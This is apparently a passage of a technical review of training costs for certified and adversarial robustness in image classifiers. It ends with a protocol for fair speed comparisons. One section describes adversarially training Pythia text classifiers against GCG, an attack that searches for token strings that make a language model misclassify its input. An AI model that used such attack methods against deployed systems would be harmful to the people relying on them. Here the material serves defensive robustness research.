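Matrix multiplications mix only the values at one position of the image, so a network also needs a way to combine neighbouring positions. BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions, which require Fourier transforms. LipNeXt instead moves a sixteenth of the channels (the values stored at each position) one position in each of four directions: up, down, left and right. The other three-quarters stay in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so each block of the network can shift a different combination of channels.

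A shift takes no arithmetic and preserves length exactly. Hu and colleagues present a theorem that a convolution acting on each channel separately can preserve length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. A kernel with two neighbouring entries, a and b, shows why. It turns a single pixel of value 1 into a and b, so a² + b² has to be 1. It turns two neighbouring pixels of value 1 into a, a + b and b, whose squares add up to 2 + 2ab. The squares of the input add up to 2, so ab has to be 0, which means that a or b is 0.

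The theorem as printed needs one more condition, because it can fail when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length. The theorem still holds for the usual small kernels on larger images.

The shifts wrap around at the edges, so values leaving on the right come back on the left. Before shifting, the network adds a learned number to each position to mark its location. Without any shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels lowers it to 79.0%, perhaps because information about where the values came from is then lost.

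LipNeXt's non-linear step takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Like the matrices and the shifts, this step can't push two inputs further apart, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt trains with EMMA, the margin loss from LiResNet, so training needs no attack loop.

### ImageNet times

Hu and colleagues timed training on one machine with eight H100 processors. They trained the largest network on two such machines and converted its training time to the equivalent for one machine. Certified accuracy is for ℓ2 perturbations, and none of the networks was trained on generated images.

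| Network | Weights | Arithmetic | Minutes per epoch | Radius 1: clean / certified (%) | Radius 36/255: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 32-bit | 5.3 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | complex | 10.5 | – | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 16-bit | 8.9 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 55.9 / 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 16-bit | 17.8 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 57.0 / 41.2 |

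The billion-weight LipNeXt takes less time per epoch than BRONet, which has a twelfth as many weights. Doubling LipNeXt's size doubles its time per epoch, as expected from the number of passes.

LipNeXt is fast partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that current graphics processors handle at least twice as fast as 32-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so it had to run in 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms produce complex numbers, and Hu and colleagues say that software support for these is so limited that BRONet needs about as much memory and compute as 64-bit arithmetic would. LipNeXt's stability at low precision is an advantage of its design, but better software support for complex numbers could narrow the gap with BRONet without any change to the method.

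The comparison includes neither an adversarially trained network nor an unconstrained one. If an unconstrained network with a billion weights also took 8.9 minutes per epoch without an attack, ten-step PGD would take roughly 70 to 100 minutes, depending on which of the two pass counts is used, and free training would take about 9. So LipNeXt is probably much faster than multi-step PGD at this size, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

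### Does certified accuracy keep rising?

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on interval bounds. Certified accuracy rose with each increase in size, but the largest network had only 17 million weights. Hu and colleagues tested much larger networks, varying the width and depth of LipNeXt on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at ℓ2 radius 1. The table compares networks of about the same size, made either by widening a 32-layer network or by adding layers to one of width 2,048. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

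| Weights (approximate) | 32 layers, increasing width (%) | Width 2,048, increasing depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5 / 22.9 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 million | 43.5 / 24.5 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 45.8 / 26.2 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 48.5 / 28.2 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 51.7 / 30.0 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Doubling the number of weights by widening the network adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth seems to stop helping at 64 layers, but this is uncertain. The 128-layer, 2,048-wide design from the depth series scores about two points higher in a separate comparison of billion-weight networks, with 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy. In that comparison, the 32-layer network still reaches 30.0% certified accuracy, more than both shallower and deeper networks.

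On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion weights adds 1.3 points to LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255, but doubles the training time. More data can help as much as more weights. BRONet, with 86 million weights and trained with additional generated images, certifies 40.7% at 36/255, slightly more than the one-billion-weight LipNeXt and half a point less than the two-billion-weight one. LipNeXt might also gain from generated images, but its ImageNet results don't include them.

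LipNeXt also does not overtake randomized smoothing at the larger ℓ2 radius of 1. The largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at that radius. SmoothAdv certified 28% at radius 2 in 2019, and those certificates also hold at radius 1. However, smoothing's certificates are probabilistic, and Hu and colleagues consider even a false-certificate rate of 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses.

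On a small dataset, a larger network can certify fewer images. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images added, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255.

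### Adversarial training at scale

Adversarial training also needs more data as networks grow. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-S and ViT-B on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. ViT-B has four times as many weights but is only 0.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack (41.16% compared with 40.53%).

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much size and data each contribute. They fitted the test loss with a formula of the kind used for language models,

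$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With poor ones, extra data helps less, and more of the compute should go into a larger network.

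By this formula, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for its dataset. It had 267 million weights and kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights and more images reached 71.59%. By the same formula, halving the size of the best network and training it longer takes only about 10% more compute, which is worthwhile if the network will be run often.

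Their best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 31 points higher than PGD training gave the seven-layer benchmark network under the same attack and radius. Training took more than 10²¹ operations, about nine times as many as standard training on the same images would have taken. Adversarial training can use hundreds of millions of generated images to greatly improve empirical robustness, and interval-bound methods have not yet shown a gain this large.

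Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with further scaling, accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s. They checked this limit by showing people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people also recognise every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Some attacked images had come to look like another class, or like nothing in particular. The three participants were on the research team, so the close match with the predicted limit is only suggestive. If the limit holds up, even a perfect training method couldn't reach 100% on this benchmark.

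On ImageNet, the largest adversarially trained networks are about the size of LipNeXt. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with about 1.1 billion weights, on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. The network beat the previous records under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used generated images instead and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack. It also reports that the training loss could start to oscillate at this scale, which led to overfitting. LipNeXt's 41.2% is a guaranteed accuracy from a network trained on ImageNet alone, so the 30-point gap between it and 71.54% doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the attack.

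### Language models

For language models, the compute for an attack step relative to a training step doesn't depend on model size either. But a larger model may need fewer steps to become robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates the total compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness. It uses data released by Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, as text classifiers.

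Each round of training attacked 200 texts with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model misclassify the text, and then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked texts. Canale counted all the compute, including the attacks, until a stronger version of GCG succeeded at most 10% of the time. The model also had to stay within that limit at the next test and keep its clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. He registered the analysis before looking at the results.

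On spam detection, the main task, the compute needed for adversarial training grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. From the smallest model to the largest, N grew about 340-fold and this compute about 33-fold. All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, and adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. Adversarial training compute grew more slowly than N mostly because larger models needed fewer training examples. The number needed fell as N^−0.42, and each example takes compute proportional to N, so the total should grow as N^0.58.

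| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The true exponents may be higher. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to use similar compute at every size, and they strengthened the training attack more slowly in the longer runs. Canale points out that this probably inflated the compute the small models needed. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but the exponent estimated from them, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponents are higher.

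Training against a weaker attack didn't save compute. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens instead of GCG, GCG's success rate didn't fall to 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

The 10% target also assumes an attacker with a fixed amount of compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the study behind the data, found that extra attack compute generally achieved less against larger models on four tasks, including spam and film reviews. On password matching and word length, model size made almost no difference. According to Canale, the study also found that attackers gain more from scaling up than defenders using adversarial training do, so a model that meets the target today could fail against an attacker with more compute.

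LipNeXt uses certified training without an attack and has two billion weights, close to the size of the largest of these classifiers, but it classifies only images. Its guarantee doesn't carry over directly to text, because replacing a token isn't a small ℓ2 change to the input. Another obstacle is that language models rely on attention, which Hu and colleagues left out of LipNeXt because its sensitivity is hard to bound. They leave training on large collections of paired images and text to future work.

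## Measuring the cost of a whole run

A method that saves time on each update can lose much of that saving by training for more epochs, as MACER did against SmoothAdv. The total also includes the runs spent on tuning and, for anyone who needs a guarantee, the time to certify each input:

$$\text{total} = \text{runs}\times\text{epochs}\times\text{time per epoch} \;+\; \text{inputs}\times\text{time per certificate}.$$

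A speed-up in the time per epoch changes only one of these five factors.

### Break-even

IBP with a clean loss takes 3T per update, and PGD with K attack steps takes (K + 1)T by the usual count. Over the same number of epochs they tie at K = 2, and IBP wins only when K is above 2. If IBP needs more epochs than PGD, it stays ahead as long as

$$\frac{\text{IBP epochs}}{\text{PGD epochs}} < \frac{K+1}{3}.$$

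The lower count, which leaves out weight gradients during the attack, gives a stricter limit of (2K + 3)/9.

| Attack steps K | Limit by the usual count | Limit by the lower count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.67 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 2.56 |

IBP uses no more total compute than one-step adversarial training if it runs for at most two-thirds as many epochs. It can run for up to 367 epochs by the usual count, or 256 by the lower one, before it uses more compute than 100 epochs of ten-step PGD.

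The number of epochs chosen for each method can determine which takes less compute. CTBench trained its weak PGD baseline for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 240 epochs. Melis and colleagues trained a more robust PGD network for only 30, with a different optimiser and learning rate, though its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. CTBench also trained its IBP networks for 240 epochs at this radius, which at 3T per update takes as much compute as 720 epochs of standard training. If the PGD attack had ten steps, the 240-epoch run would take as much compute as 2,640 standard epochs, and the 30-epoch run as much as 330. IBP would then be 3.7 times as fast as the longer PGD run but take 2.2 times as long as the shorter one.

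### The warm-up problem

IBP training used to need far more than 240 epochs, because earlier methods began with ordinary training and then raised ε so slowly that this warm-up alone could last 900 to 1,900 epochs. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cut the whole run to 160 epochs and improved certified accuracy. The table shows the paper's comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with times converted to hours on a single graphics processor (GPU-hours).

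| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 45.0 | 31.56 |
| CROWN-IBP, original version | 3,200 | 101.4 | 33.06 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58.2 | 33.38 |
| CROWN-IBP with a learned activation function | 3,200 | 153.2 | 34.92 |
| IBP, short schedule | 160 | 2.4 | 32.99 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, short schedule | 160 | 3.0 | 30.33 |
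| Shi and colleagues | 160 | 2.6 | 34.42 |

Loss fusion bounds the loss directly, so CROWN-IBP no longer needs a separate sweep for every class. It cuts a warm-up epoch to 2.6 times the length of a standard one, but from the table it appears to need a long schedule to work well.

Shi and colleagues claim to cut GPU-hours by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with the earlier methods, and their timings give 17 to 58. The earlier runs used four GPUs, so elapsed time fell by a factor of only 4 to 14. All of the saving over Gowal and colleagues' IBP came from the shorter schedule, because the new method takes slightly more GPU time per epoch (59 seconds compared with 51).

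The long warm-up had compensated for two faults. One was the explosive growth of the intervals in an untrained network. A layer with n inputs adds up n interval widths, each multiplied by the size of a weight, and the ReLU then halves the result on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|,$$

where E|W| is the average size of a weight. With a common default initialisation this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

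Smaller weights shrink the clean values as well as the intervals, so the intervals are no narrower relative to the signal. The new initialisation keeps the loss from starting very high, but it can't make an untrained network's bounds informative, which may be why it didn't help by itself. Shi and colleagues suspect that the weaker signal harms early training, when ε is still small.

IBP also switched off too many units. A ReLU that is off for every permitted input always outputs zero, so turning units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But a unit that is always off contributes nothing to the classification. Shi and colleagues found that shorter warm-ups made the problem worse. To counter it, they put batch normalisation after every layer, which centres the intervals near zero and keeps more units in use. Earlier networks had batch normalisation in only some layers or none.

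The method also adds two penalties during warm-up. One applies when the intervals in a layer become much wider than those at the input, and the other applies when active and inactive units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both fade out as ε reaches its target.

Batch normalisation made the largest difference, raising certified accuracy from 30.57% to 32.99% with 160 epochs of training. Adding the two penalties raised it to 33.66%, and then adding the initialisation raised it to 34.42%. Plain IBP with batch normalisation did better in 160 epochs than Gowal and colleagues' IBP had in 3,200, although the networks differed slightly.

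In these tests, a standard epoch took 30.0 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8, which is 1.8 times as long and close to the 2T expected for IBP without a clean loss. The 160-epoch run, including the penalties, took 2.6 hours, about twice as long as 160 epochs of standard training. Based on the lower pass count, 160 epochs would take about 10 hours with ten-step PGD and 2.2 hours with a one-step attack. The shorter warm-up therefore restored IBP's advantage over multi-step attacks but not over one-step ones.

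### When adversarial training takes less time

In a comparison in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025), a form of adversarial training took half as long as IBP. The paper's method, linearity grafting, makes an adversarially trained network easier to verify by replacing some of its ReLUs with straight lines whose slope and height the network learns. A verifier can handle a straight line exactly, but it has to approximate a ReLU that might be on or off.

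The method chooses ReLUs that are often undecided and that pass a wide interval through a large weight to the next layer. It then fine-tunes the network with a one-step attack and the gradient-alignment penalty from FGSM-GA. Han and Kim compared the method with certified training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, using a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. CTBench is listed as a separate method.

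| Method | Training (minutes) | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) | Certified (%) | Verification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 77.26 | 61.47 | 51.78 | 49.50 | 4.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 183.45 | 71.52 | 62.01 | 57.00 | 17.32 |
| CTBench | 184.47 | 70.99 | 61.06 | 58.30 | 6.86 |
| Linearity grafting | 38.57 | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.60 | 29.44 |

The reversal is partly due to the number of attack steps. With K = 1, IBP should take longer than one-step training, up to one and a half times as long over equal epochs. The gradient-alignment penalty should narrow that gap because it adds passes to one-step training. However, the measured gap is wider, with IBP taking twice as long.

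Differences in the schedules probably account for the rest, but the paper doesn't give the total number of epochs for any row, or say whether the 38.57 minutes include the initial adversarial training. A rough calculation suggests that this is too short for the full training. If IBP ran for 160 epochs, as in Shi and colleagues' schedule, each epoch took 29 seconds. At their ratio of 1.8 between IBP and standard training, a standard epoch would take about 16 seconds. One-step training takes at least 1.7 times as long as standard training, or about 26 seconds per epoch before the penalty. At that rate, 38.57 minutes allows fewer than 90 epochs, but the published settings lower the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Either the time covers only part of the training, or the IBP run was longer or its code slower than assumed here.

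The paper doesn't state how many attack steps the hybrids used either. MTL-IBP took 2.4 times as long as IBP, which fits two or three attack steps if both ran for the same number of epochs.

Han and Kim attribute the gap to propagating bounds and to the loose bounds early in certified training, and they expect it to widen on larger networks. This does not follow from the pass counts, since a larger network slows every pass alike. Grafting also did worse on a larger network with 17 million weights, where the same version of the method certified only 32.30% of the images. Adding a loss term and making the weights sparser brought this back up to 51.40%.

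Verifying the network uses up the time saved in training. Han and Kim verified the first 1,000 test images, skipping any that the network misclassified or that PGD had already attacked successfully. If their verification times are averages per image, verification took 4.7 hours for the grafted network and 38 minutes for the IBP network. Grafting saved 39 minutes of training, which its slower verification cancels out after about 160 test images.

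### Certifying the inputs

Each certificate covers one input, so the total time to compute certificates grows with the number of inputs. The compute per certificate varies greatly between methods.

| Certificate | Compute for one image |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1 forward pass |
| Interval bounds | about 2 forward passes |
| Randomized smoothing | about 100,000 forward passes |
| Complete verifier | commonly up to 1,000 seconds |

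The Lipschitz certificate takes almost no compute, but with smoothing, certification can take more compute than training. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes a billion forward passes. A standard training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so certification is equivalent to roughly 6,700 epochs of standard training. Plain noise training took 150 epochs. MACER trained for 440 epochs with 16 noisy copies of each image, which is equivalent to about 7,000 standard epochs, so certifying the test set once takes nearly as much compute as training with MACER. Certifying only a few hundred images takes far less.

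A complete verifier is an exact solver that runs until it proves the image safe, finds an attack or reaches its time limit. With the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image, adversarially trained networks take a very long time to check. Melis and colleagues tried ten test images on which their PGD-trained network for radius 2/255 resists AutoAttack, and the verifier ran out of time on all ten. If it did so on every such image, checking the full test set would take 84 days without proving any image safe.

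Networks from hybrid training are much easier to verify, but verifying them still takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP configurations on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,585 hours verifying their best SABR configurations. With about ten networks for each method, that is 130 to 145 hours per network. Training with AD-CERT, a hybrid method of similar design, took 7.4 hours at this radius, although on different hardware.

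Much of this time was unnecessary, since lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which configurations performed best. Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than an order of magnitude, but the totals fell by a factor of six to seven. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same result required a limit of 250 seconds.

The benefit of slow verification depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce published results for MTL-IBP in which a fast, approximate verifier certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while a complete one certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so someone who continually certifies new images at that radius would lose less than one percentage point by using the fast verifier. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future research aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than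 giving verifiers more time.

### The cost of tuning

Papers usually report the training time for the final run, after the researchers have chosen the settings. CTBench used up to 250 trial runs per benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues used 300 for each method, in three searches of 100. At 2.6 hours per run, as in Shi and colleagues' test, 300 runs would take about 33 days on one processor. A method that trains three times as fast as another takes longer overall if it needs more than three times as many trials.

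The search is hard to shorten because results kept improving up to the hundredth trial, although fifty trials in each of the three searches often came close to the final result. Kaulen and colleagues saved time by scoring the trials with fast verifiers and running the complete verifier only on the most promising networks. The fast scores usually predicted the final ranking well. The main exception was MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the rank correlation was only 0.33.

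They needed so many trials to find each method's whole Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without lowering the other. A single published configuration may lie anywhere on this front or well below it.

The results at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 show how misleading a single configuration can be. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The retuned column shows one point from each front.

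| Method | CTBench (%) | Retuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

With the CTBench settings, CROWN-IBP trailed MTL-IBP by 11.2 points of clean accuracy and 7.3 points of certified accuracy. After retuning, both gaps were about 3.5 points. CROWN-IBP uses no attack, so more than half of the attack's apparent benefit in this comparison came from tuning. Retuning barely changed IBP's results, so its gap to the hybrids does not seem to come from tuning.

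At 8/255, all four methods had configurations on the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy overall. The differences were small, and a researcher could therefore make either group look better by picking one configuration of each method. A claim that a faster method "matches" a slower one could also depend on which configurations the researcher compared.

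Some of the best settings also lengthen the run. IBP improved when training spent more time on the clean loss, with longer warm-ups than in earlier work. A schedule tuned for speed may differ from one tuned for accuracy, so training time and accuracy should be measured on the same run.

Published accuracies are probably also too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main study to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When they instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, every method did worse at 2/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop could come from having fewer images to train on, if the held-out images never went back into the training set.

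### A protocol for comparisons

A fair test of a claimed speed-up would follow these rules:

1. **Match the task.** Use the same architecture, training data, norm and ε for every method.
2. **Match the machine.** Use the same processors and number format, and report GPU-hours if the number of processors differs. If a method can't run in 16-bit arithmetic, say so and time both methods in 32-bit as well.
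3. **Include fast attacks.** Compare with a one-step attack and free training as well as ten-step PGD, and test the one-step network against a multi-step attack in case its robustness has collapsed.
4. **Match the tuning.** Give each method the same number of trial runs, choose settings on validation images, and include the trials in the reported cost.
5. **Let each method choose its schedule.** Report the time per update, the number of epochs and the total time, including warm-up, pre-training and any teacher network.
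6. **Show the trade-off.** Report several configurations of each method, with repeated runs. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to half a point between runs, so smaller differences mean little.
7. **Time the certificates.** State the time per input, the verifier's time limit and the number of inputs tested.
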